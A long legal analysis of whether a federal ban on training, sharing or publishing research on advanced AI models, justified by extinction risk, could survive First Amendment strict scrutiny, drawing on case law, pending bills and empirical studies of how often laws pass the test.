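# Whether preventing human extinction from AI could satisfy strict scrutiny under the First Amendment

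## The test and the laws it would be applied to

Strict scrutiny is the hardest constitutional test that American courts apply to a law. When a law restricts speech because of what the speech is about, courts strike it down unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The test matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers and members of Congress now want to ban the most advanced AI systems, arguing that these systems could cause human extinction. Some versions of a ban would stop people from publishing computer files and scientific papers.

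The First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech ..." It binds every branch of the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. It does not bind private companies, so an AI developer that keeps its own research secret raises no constitutional question. Courts have never read "no law" literally. They allow the government to punish fraud, true threats, incitement to imminent violence and other narrow categories of speech. For most other speech, they choose a test based on how the law operates.

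### Content-based laws

The leading case on when strict scrutiny applies is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Gilbert, a town in Arizona, regulated outdoor signs according to their subject. Signs with an ideological message could measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while signs directing people to an event were limited to six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. A small church with no building of its own put up signs each weekend to tell people where it was meeting. The town cited the church twice, and the church sued.

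In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the town's lawyers said that Gilbert did not object to the church's message. The Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed," and that such a law faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent. A good purpose would therefore not exempt a content-based law against dangerous AI from strict scrutiny. A court would consider that purpose only when applying the test, as the interest the law serves.

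*Reed* has limits. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court did not treat a billboard rule as content-based merely because an official had to read the sign to apply it. The rule depended on whether the sign advertised something at the sign's location, regardless of topic.

### What the government must prove

A compelling interest is a government purpose important enough to justify restricting a fundamental right. Gilbert cited its interests in the town's appearance and traffic safety. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that these were compelling, but ruled against the town because its sign code failed the second requirement, narrow tailoring.

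That requirement, narrow tailoring, means that the law should fit its purpose closely and restrict little speech beyond what the purpose needs. A law can fail to fit in two ways. It is overinclusive if it restricts speech that does not cause the harm. For example, a ban on dangerous AI models would be overinclusive if it also covered a harmless translation model that took as much computing to build. A law is underinclusive if it leaves alone conduct that causes the same harm. Gilbert's code was underinclusive because event signs were no uglier or more distracting than the ideological signs that the town allowed in unlimited numbers.

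Courts also require that the law use the least restrictive means, so no alternative that burdens less speech may serve the purpose as well. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court reviewed a federal rule requiring cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night, so that children would not catch glimpses through imperfect scrambling. Another part of the same statute let any household ask its operator to block a channel. The Court struck down the broader rule because the government had not shown that household blocking, if properly advertised, would be ineffective.

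In *Playboy*, the government had the burden of proof. In an ordinary challenge to an economic regulation, the challenger must show that the law has no rational basis, and the legislature needs no evidence. Under strict scrutiny, the government must justify the law and show that the alternatives its opponents propose would be less effective, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) put the same burden on the government when a challenger asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law during the litigation.

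Laws rarely survive this test, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). Courts are stricter still with prior restraints, which are orders or rules that forbid a communication before anyone makes it.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws and is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law, but it need not choose the least restrictive means.

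### Whether training and weights are speech

Strict scrutiny applies here only if the law restricts speech, and lawyers disagree about whether a ban on advanced AI would. To train a language model, a developer runs an algorithm over a huge body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

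The best argument for strict scrutiny starts from the human speech used to train a model. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data that encode a body of human speech. People choose that speech, and their choices shape what the model represents. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no principled reason to deny that protection to a compilation in the form of weights, though he concedes the point is contestable. He limits the argument to language models and leaves aside systems that play Go or fold proteins.

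Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein took the other side the same year, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. Humans neither write model weights nor can read them; leading specialists needed months of work and a great deal of computing to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. Weights therefore carry no particular message from one person to another. On this view, a law restricting the release of weights targets what they do when someone runs them, and courts have repeatedly upheld that kind of restriction even for source code, which programmers do write and read. The three accept that the First Amendment would still void some AI laws, such as one forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

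Paradis replies to the legibility objection that a digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it, and nobody doubts that images are speech. The analogy is weakened by the fact that decoding an image file recovers a picture that someone made or chose, while running a model produces text that nobody composed in advance. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, avoids the problem of the missing author by arguing from the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive a Chinese propaganda magazine without first filing a request with the post office. Barthold is concerned with the text that models generate, but a researcher who wanted to download a banned model could try the same argument.

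Even if training is speech, strict scrutiny would apply only if the law were also content-based. A compute threshold, which limits the total number of calculations used to train a model, applies regardless of what the model is about. The government could compare it to the limit on loudspeaker volume in a New York park that the Supreme Court upheld under a less demanding test in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Paradis would instead compare it to a law regulating image resolution, which he thinks would face strict scrutiny. The government's comparison seems closer for a bare threshold. It fits a ban on research papers much less well, because everyone agrees that papers are speech and the ban would single them out by subject.

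This report assumes that strict scrutiny applies to all of it, because that is the hardest test for the government to meet, and a law that passed it would pass the easier tests too.

### Three example laws

The most detailed model for a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they set the limits low for that reason. Some existing models exceed the upper limit. They estimate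 that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A developer could not lawfully train either one again from scratch, but people could keep using current systems.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The bill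 would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields or take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some violators could be banned from the industry for ten years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and also describes a "corporate death penalty". Both bills are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considers them unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

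Another bill, S. 2938 from 2025, defines an advanced system by a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, so the thresholds in the three proposals differ by up to a factor of a hundred. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, targets the buildings that house the computers, which puts it much further from anything a court would call speech.

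A limit on training is not enough by itself, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of calculations. A model trained just under the limit a few years from now could outperform one trained well above it today. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their threshold with restrictions on research that advances toward superintelligence or would help people evade inspection. That category of research is hard to define. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogs 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance with such restrictions, names frontier and general-purpose capabilities research as the main targets, and chip design and decentralized training methods as possible ones. It takes no position on where the boundary should be.

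Publishing a model's weights creates a different problem, because copies remain usable whatever happens to the developer. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein were defending, came close to banning such publication. The governor vetoed the bill, which would have required a developer to certify that its model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or else take precautions against misuse. A developer probably could not take those precautions after posting the weights online.

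The statute below follows the House bill in its threshold and penalties, and the draft treaty in its exemption for existing models. The other exemptions are invented, and are meant to be generous enough to give the government a law it could plausibly defend.

> **Section 1. Definition.** A "covered model" is an AI model whose training, including fine-tuning, used 10^25 or more integer or floating-point operations.
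>
> **Section 2. Training ban.** No person shall train a covered model.
>
> **Section 3. Weights ban.** No person shall publish the weights of a covered model or transfer them to another person.
>
> **Section 4. Research ban.** No person shall publish a method, result or computer program knowing that it would substantially reduce the computation, cost or skill needed to train a covered model, or would make such training easier to hide.
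>
> **Section 5. Exemptions.** (a) Section 2 does not apply to a model that works only within one scientific field, such as protein structure or weather, and cannot produce general text or computer code. (b) This Act does not forbid using a model trained before enactment. (c) Section 3 does not apply to weights already public at enactment, or to a transfer to a federal agency or a federally approved safety tester. (d) Section 4 does not apply to methods already public at enactment, to research on detecting or preventing dangerous behavior in AI systems, or to discussion of AI policy.
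>
> **Section 6. Penalties.** An individual who recklessly violates section 2 or 3, or who knowingly violates section 4, faces a fine, up to 20 years in prison, and a ban of up to ten years from work in the AI industry. A company that does so faces a fine.

Sections 2, 3 and 4 contain the training ban, the weights ban and the research ban, and a court could uphold one and strike down another. The research ban is less restrictive than the draft treaty in one respect, because it forbids only publication and lets scientists do the research. But that makes it harder to defend under the First Amendment, which protects publication more clearly than the research itself.

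An exemption that improves the statute's tailoring may also help trigger strict scrutiny, the test that requires such tailoring. Without exemption (a), the training ban limits only computation, and the government can argue that it is content-neutral. With the exemption, the statute classifies models by subject, much as the town of Gilbert classified signs.

### AI litigation as of December 2026

No known court ruling addresses whether preventing human extinction from AI can justify restricting speech. Current AI cases concern discrimination, sexual images and consumer information, and most have produced little law on free speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide after he talked with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida wrote that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The case settled, as Barthold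 recounts, and no appeals court reviewed the remark.

A Colorado lawsuit came closest to the question of training. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block SB 24-205, a state law that required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination." xAI made four claims, according to Cahill's *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026): free speech, interference with interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. In the speech claim, xAI argued that compliance would force it to change how it trained its chatbot, Grok, and what Grok output, to match the state's views on contested subjects. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but its own complaint rested on equal protection, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic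 Discrimination' Law* (2026). On May 14, Colorado repealed the statute and replaced it with SB 26-189, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports. No ruling on the speech claim is known.

xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that generates realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

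That leaves California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he started from strict scrutiny because the law dictates what a company must say. But he concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare products, so he applied the version of intermediate scrutiny that courts use for commercial speech. He also warned that xAI might still win. A government defending the research ban could hardly make the same argument, because a scientific paper does not offer anything for sale.

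The parties dispute the level of scrutiny before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared skeptical of the company when they heard argument on November 18. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and no report of one had appeared by early December.

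A ruling for California would not settle much about a ban, since AB 2013 requires companies to speak and doesn't stop anyone from publishing. But recent disclosure cases bear on how judges treat disputed risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe decisions striking down mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. In both areas the government had more trouble when the required statement concerned a contested or future harm, even though it was asking companies only to describe the risk.

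## How often laws survive strict scrutiny

Research has found that courts uphold laws under strict scrutiny fairly often, so the government would not automatically lose a case about an AI ban if the court applied that test. However, the speech laws that courts uphold are usually much narrower than a ban on training or publishing AI models. These findings contradict the law professor Gerald Gunther's 1972 description of strict scrutiny as "'strict' in theory and fatal in fact," which generations of lawyers learned.

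### Winkler's counts

Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) checked Gunther's claim against every published federal decision from 1990 through 2003 that applied strict scrutiny in a final ruling. Winkler started from a list of more than 4,000 cases and found 459 applications. An application is one court's ruling on one legal provision, so a decision about two provisions could count twice. Courts upheld the law in 137 of the 459, or 30 percent. The table gives his figures for each right, and for speech laws by the level of government that made them.

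| Group of cases | Applications | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Religious liberty | 73 | 59% |
| Freedom of association | 33 | 33% |
| Racial and similar discrimination | 85 | 27% |
| Other fundamental rights | 46 | 24% |
| Free speech, all laws | 222 | 22% |
| Free speech, federal laws | 37 | 59% |
| Free speech, state laws | 114 | 21% |
| Free speech, local laws | 70 | 4% |
| All rights | 459 | 30% |

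Laws survived least often in free speech cases, but apart from religious liberty the differences between rights were small enough to be due to chance. The level of government mattered far more. *Free Speech Federalism* (Winkler 2009) re-examined the speech cases and reported similar rates, with courts upholding 56 percent of federal laws, 24 percent of state laws and 3 percent of local laws. Judging by the earlier study's case numbers in the table, the federal rate is based on a few dozen rulings.

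Winkler also ran a regression to check whether other factors, such as the right at stake, the level of the court or the year, explained the federal advantage. With those factors held constant, the odds that a court would uphold an act of Congress were nearly four times the odds for a state statute. Regulations from federal agencies had no clear advantage. That difference could matter for the House bill, since judges might give more respect to a compute threshold that Congress wrote than to one that the new department had tightened.

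Strict scrutiny became harder to pass between 1990 and 2003. In Winkler's data, which cover all rights, courts upheld just over 40 percent of laws in 1990 through 1992 and about 20 percent in 2001 through 2003. The data end twelve years before *Reed* made it easier for courts to classify a law as content-based. *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (Valeska, 2026) covers more recent years but counts decisions under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Challengers to speech restrictions won about 40 percent of 434 federal appeals from 2006 to 2025, compared with about 27 percent in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. Judges seem to have become more demanding under intermediate scrutiny, so strict scrutiny probably has not become much easier to satisfy.

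### The Supreme Court's own record

The Supreme Court gives a much lower count for its own speech cases. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it used intermediate scrutiny to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Explaining why it did not use strict scrutiny, the majority wrote that in the First Amendment context the Court had "held only once that a law triggered but satisfied strict scrutiny." That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a federal ban on knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations. The majority called that case unusual because the Court had deferred to the executive branch on national security.

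The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* lists a second case in which a law survived, *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Five justices upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations. The *Paxton* majority explained in a footnote that it left this case out because only four of the five thought strict scrutiny applied. Justice Ginsburg, the fifth, would have applied a more lenient test.

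The same reasoning would exclude *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), which the footnote does not mention. Tennessee had banned campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place entrance. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law, relying on a long history of voter intimidation and on the restrictions all fifty states placed on activity around the polls. They did not make Tennessee prove that it needed 100 feet rather than 25, since a voter could walk the difference in about 15 seconds. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought an easier test applied because the area around a polling place is not a traditional site of public debate.

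The Court has also upheld campaign finance laws under the test. Winkler counts *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990) and *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), both of which allowed limits on corporate spending around elections. The Court overruled *Austin* and that part of *McConnell* in *Citizens United* (2010). The Court has therefore upheld one, three or at least five speech laws under strict scrutiny, depending on whether the count includes opinions that only four justices fully joined and decisions that are no longer good law.

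For an AI ban, the *Paxton* majority's description of strict scrutiny matters more than the exact count of laws that have survived it. The majority wrote that strict scrutiny works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances." The websites had argued that ordinary age checks in shops would pass, and the majority replied that a test loose enough to approve them would be weaker in other cases. It also cited *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Court upheld a ban on selling sexual material to minors while doubting that science had established the harm. The majority said the Court could not have set that doubt aside so easily under strict scrutiny.

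Three justices seem to think strict scrutiny is easier for a law to survive. They dissented in *Paxton* because they wanted to apply it, but Justice Kagan wrote for them that the Texas law "might well pass," according to Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

### Fallon's three versions of the test

Justices disagree this much about strict scrutiny partly because they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007), Fallon argues that courts use three different tests under that name.

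The most stringent version of strict scrutiny is a nearly absolute ban, which lets the government infringe a right only to avert a catastrophe or something close to one. The *Paxton* majority's language about extraordinary circumstances fits this version best. A second version treats strict scrutiny as a search for bad motives. If a law fits its stated purpose poorly, the judge suspects that the legislature had another aim, such as silencing its critics. Winkler reads Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in *Burson* this way, because Kennedy saw no illegitimate motive behind the Tennessee law. The third version is weighted balancing, in which the judge compares the law's benefits with its harms and gives somewhat more weight to protecting the right.

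An AI ban would have different odds under the balancing and nearly absolute versions of strict scrutiny. With balancing, the size of the harm can make up for a low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would lower the chance of extinction from 3 percent to 2 percent. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of 80 million lives, and a judge who weighed it that way would strike down the ban only if it caused very large harms. A judge applying the nearly absolute version would readily agree that extinction is a catastrophe, but might object that the ban does not avert it, because two-thirds of the risk would remain.

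If a court looks for bad motives, the government starts in a fairly strong position because a compute threshold does not favor one political opinion over another. A challenger would probably look at the exemptions. The one for models trained before enactment would protect companies that already own powerful models from new competitors. The government could answer that this exemption spares existing users and that the danger comes from more advanced models, but the judge would want evidence that Congress did not write it to benefit those companies.

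Fallon also notes that, when he wrote, the Supreme Court had not decided whether an overinclusive law can stand if nothing narrower would reduce the danger as much. His example is a precaution against a terrorist attack. The training ban raises the same question because it would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones.

Fallon argues that courts should ask whether such a law's benefits justify its burden on rights, given alternatives that would burden rights less but work less well. Under that approach, the government could lose even if it proved that the ban was the most effective measure available. It could also win with a ban that covered many harmless models, if the ban reduced the risk enough.

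Winkler sorted his cases by right, institution, court and year, but not by version of the test, so his rates average over all three versions. Courts upheld 59 percent of the laws in his religious liberty cases, and he compares the scrutiny there to intermediate scrutiny. When officials excluded speakers from public property because of their views, courts upheld the exclusion in one of 28 cases. According to Fallon, individual justices also vary the test depending on how important they think the right is. A justice who doubted that model weights are speech might agree to apply strict scrutiny but do so leniently.

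### What the rates say about an AI ban

Courts upheld federal speech laws 59 percent of the time, but that rate may be a poor guide to how a federal AI ban would fare, because 20 of the 37 rulings concerned access to court proceedings and records. In a typical case, a trial judge had closed a hearing or sealed a file, and newspapers or broadcasters sought access. Winkler acknowledges that such orders do not technically restrict speech, since reporters may publish the same information if they get it elsewhere. Judges may also uphold these orders out of sympathy for other judges who are trying to run a trial.

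Removing those rulings leaves 17, of which courts upheld 10, or 59 percent, so the rate barely changes. With so few rulings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80 percent, even if the 17 were a random sample of federal speech laws. Eight of them involved indecency rules. The rest included campaign laws, and courts upheld all of the campaign laws. None of Winkler's categories covers scientific publication. The closest match for the research ban may be his group of miscellaneous speech laws, which ranges from bans on fortune-telling to limits on renting violent video games. Courts upheld 4 of those 41 laws, so using that group instead of federal speech laws would lower the base rate for an AI ban from 59 percent to 10 percent.

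The choice of test also distorts the survival rate. Judges who want to uphold a speech law can often find a reason to apply an easier test, which keeps the case out of the strict scrutiny count. AEI's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the majority did this to save the Texas law. The TikTok litigation shows another way a case can drop out of the count. In December 2024 a federal appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and upheld the law on national security grounds. The Supreme Court affirmed a month later under intermediate scrutiny. Winkler included only the last published ruling in each dispute, so his rules would exclude the appeals court's decision. Judges willing to uphold an AI ban might avoid strict scrutiny by calling the ban content-neutral.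 A ruling that did apply strict scrutiny would more likely come from judges who had already rejected that argument.

Winkler notes that courts probably write opinions more often when they strike a law down than when they uphold it, so his figures may understate how many laws survive. He also left out preliminary injunctions. A challenge to an AI ban would probably begin with a request for one, as xAI's Minnesota case did, and an early order blocking the ban could matter more to the government than winning the case years later.

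Another problem is that people tend to settle or abandon disputes with an obvious winner. According to a well-known theory of litigation, the remaining cases are close, and each side should win about half of them whatever the legal standard. The government won only 30 percent of strict scrutiny cases, which does not fit the theory exactly, but Winkler found some support for it. Appeals courts upheld 39 percent of laws, while trial courts upheld 23 percent in cases that ended there. In cases that went on to a published appeal, trial courts had upheld 34 percent, which suggests that people appealed the harder cases.

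The rate at which laws survive strict scrutiny in ordinary disputes is a poor guide to how an AI ban would fare, because a challenge to the ban would reach a decision whether or not the case was close. Developers with billions of dollars at stake would sue even if they expected to lose, and the government could not settle by quietly declining to enforce a law meant to prevent extinction.

The biggest difficulty is that the laws that survived left much speech unrestricted. In Tennessee, a candidate's supporters could still campaign more than 100 feet from the polls. The material support law in *Humanitarian Law Project* left Americans free to praise terrorist groups on their own initiative. Winkler's lower-court cases show a similar pattern. Among campaign laws, courts upheld 7 of 17 disclosure requirements, which let people spend money as long as they reported it, but none of the four spending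 limits. In the indecency cases, courts upheld two of three restrictions on telephone sex lines and none of the five on internet speech.

These groups are tiny, but the Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Paxton*. It distinguished its earlier rulings against restrictions on telephone, cable and internet pornography on the ground that those laws had banned speech between adults, while Texas only required adults to prove their age. The research ban includes no comparable step that would let a scientist publish a covered method, and the weights ban allows transfers only to federal agencies and approved testers. If judges treat computer code and scientific methods as fully protected speech, both bans are the kind of law that the government usually fails to defend.

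## Whether preventing extinction counts as a compelling interest

Courts would probably accept human survival as a compelling interest, although no court is known to have had to decide the question. Lawyers disagree far more about whether AI threatens human survival. Kogan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* that regulators can do little about extinction risk, because many AI outputs are protected speech and the systems are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify overriding that protection. This argument is about how likely the harm is, so someone who thought that nothing matters more than human survival could still agree with it.

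Even so, the government has to name its interest before it proves the danger, and it could lose at that stage.

### The closest interests that courts have accepted

Philip Agee, a former CIA employee, traveled abroad in the 1970s exposing the agency's officers, and the Secretary of State revoked his passport. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation and wrote that "no governmental interest is more compelling than the security of the Nation."

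That sentence is weaker authority than it sounds. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny, because it held that travel abroad is subject to reasonable regulation. It dismissed Agee's free speech claim by comparing his disclosures to publishing the location of troops. It also took the phrase "obvious and unarguable" from *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), which struck down a law denying passports to members of Communist organizations. The Court accepted the government's interest in that case but found the law poorly tailored, because mere membership had only a tenuous connection to the harm Congress feared.

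During the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's governor limited religious services to 10 people in areas the state classified as red zones and to 25 in orange zones. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court majority also accepted the state's interest without explanation, calling stemming the spread of the virus "unquestionably a compelling interest." It still blocked the limits temporarily, while the appeal was pending. In a red zone, a campground or a chemical plant could admit any number of people, while nearly all of the 26 Catholic churches affected could seat at least 500. The churches and synagogues that sued had operated at a quarter or a third of capacity for months without an outbreak. The Court suggested that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building.

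The Supreme Court has also accepted an interest in physical safety. *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority wrote that, outside university admissions, the Court had recognized only two interests strong enough to justify treating people differently by race. These were remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination and "avoiding imminent and serious risks to human safety in prisons," such as a race riot.

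That short list applies to race cases. In speech cases, the Court has accepted less weighty interests. In *Williams-Yulee*, for example, it upheld a limit on campaign fundraising to protect public confidence in elected judges.

### From these interests to survival

Agee endangered intelligence officers, COVID-19 killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and a prison riot might kill dozens. If the government has a compelling interest in preventing each of the harms in these cases, it should also have one in preventing everyone's death. The government would not need to argue that future generations count, because the deaths of people now alive would be enough.

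An important interest may still fail strict scrutiny if courts cannot measure it. Harvard said that its race-conscious admissions program trained future leaders and produced new knowledge. The Supreme Court called such goals commendable but "not sufficiently coherent for purposes of strict scrutiny," because judges could not measure them or tell when the university had achieved them. In a prison, by contrast, a judge can ask whether temporarily separating inmates by race will prevent injuries.

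Preventing extinction is a much clearer goal than training leaders, since nobody would dispute what counts as failure. Success is harder to recognize, because ten years without a catastrophe would look the same whether a ban had prevented one or there had never been any danger. A court would also struggle to say when the ban had achieved its purpose and could end, which was one of the majority's main complaints about Harvard's program. The three example bans have no end date. Congress could partly fix this by making them expire after a few years unless it voted to renew them on new evidence.

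Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in the COVID-19 case suggests another reason to include an expiry date. Early in the pandemic, Chief Justice Roberts had been willing to defer to emergency orders. Gorsuch thought this deference had depended on the disease being new and was no longer warranted by late 2020. No other justice joined his opinion, but a government defending a ban in its fifth year could expect the same argument.

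A court seems unlikely to hold that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest only when the catastrophe is imminent. A challenger might argue for that requirement by pointing to the word "imminent" in the prison example, since a riot that guards expect tonight differs from a catastrophe that some researchers expect within years or decades. A court that agreed could reject the ban without examining the evidence. But the Court was describing when officials may segregate people by race, which it treats as among the most suspect things a government can do, and it put no such condition on national security or disease control. Judges would more naturally consider timing when assessing the strength of the proof.

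Some judges may worry that this interest would justify too much censorship. People have proposed extinction scenarios involving engineered viruses and particle accelerators as well as AI, and a government that only had to mention extinction could censor several sciences. Judges could stop such abuses by demanding good evidence of the danger, which would be much easier to explain to the public than denying that survival is a compelling interest.

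### Stating the interest for one claimant

A more serious difficulty is how broadly the government may describe its interest, which Fallon notes the Supreme Court has never settled. When the government cites national security, the interest could be national security as a whole or only the extra security that the challenged law provides. For an AI ban, the interest could be the survival of humanity or a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

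The government lost on this point in the Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. O Centro Espirita Beneficente Uniao do Vegetal* (2006). A church with about 130 American members drank a sacramental tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law bans. The church sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 statute that requires the government to pass strict scrutiny when it substantially burdens someone's religion. The government argued that Congress had found DMT dangerous and that the drug laws could not work with exceptions. The Court agreed that DMT is exceptionally dangerous but ruled for the church, because the government had to show a compelling interest in applying the ban to this church and had not done so.

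It also mattered that federal law had let Native Americans use peyote, another banned hallucinogen, in religious ceremonies for 35 years. Everything the government said about DMT applied equally to the drug in peyote, and the peyote exemption had not made the rest of the ban unenforceable.

The government also relied on a United Nations convention that required it to prohibit DMT. It submitted two State Department affidavits on the importance of honoring treaties, but the Court found them insufficient without evidence of the international consequences of granting one exemption. If the United States joined the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the government would need the same kind of evidence.

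*O Centro* interpreted a religion statute that requires the government to justify a burden "to the person." In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the Supreme Court took the same approach under the First Amendment itself. Philadelphia had stopped sending foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The Court considered equal treatment a weighty interest, but asked whether the city had a compelling interest in denying this agency an exception. The city's contract let an official grant exceptions at her discretion, which undermined the city's claim that it could not allow any.

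Both cases concerned religion, where claimants usually want an exemption from a law. In speech cases, people often ask a court to strike down the law entirely, and judges then weigh the interest behind the whole law. But a speaker can also challenge a law only as it applies to them, and a scientist who wanted to publish one paper would probably do this.

Suppose a scientist's paper would make training a covered model 2 percent cheaper. The government would then have to estimate how much this paper adds to the risk of extinction, not just cite the deaths of eight billion people. If the paper added a one-in-a-million risk, the expected loss would still be 8,000 lives, which most judges would find compelling. If it added a one-in-a-billion risk, the expected loss would be eight lives. Nobody has a method that can tell which estimate is closer to the truth, so the government would want to argue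 about the ban as a whole.

*O Centro* leaves the government a way to do that. The government can have a compelling interest in applying a program uniformly if it proves that exceptions would seriously damage the program. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), for example, the Court refused a religious exemption from Social Security taxes because the tax system could not function if religious groups could opt out. The government could similarly argue that the effects of individual papers add up. Fifty papers that each cut costs by 2 percent would together cut them by almost two-thirds, and no single author would be responsible. The argument is simpler for training, because one uncontrolled system might cause the catastrophe.

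The example statute's exemptions weaken the uniformity argument, some more than others. The exemptions for existing models and for models limited to one scientific field weaken it only slightly, because the government can plausibly call those models less dangerous than the ones it bans. The exemption for transfers of covered weights to approved safety testers is the most like the peyote exemption, because those weights are exactly as dangerous as the ones everyone else is barred from sharing. If an official could approve testers at will, as in *Fulton*, a rejected laboratory would have a good argument that the government had no compelling reason to refuse it. Written criteria for approval, such as security standards, would make that argument harder.

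### Laws that leave similar dangers alone

An underinclusive law can make judges doubt that its purpose is as important as the government claims. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name despite a Florida law against doing so in any "instrument of mass communication." A jury awarded her damages, but the Supreme Court reversed, partly because the law covered only mass media. A neighbor could have told the whole town her name without breaking it. Justice Scalia wrote separately that a law does not protect an interest of the highest order if it "leaves appreciable damage to that supposedly vital interest unprohibited."

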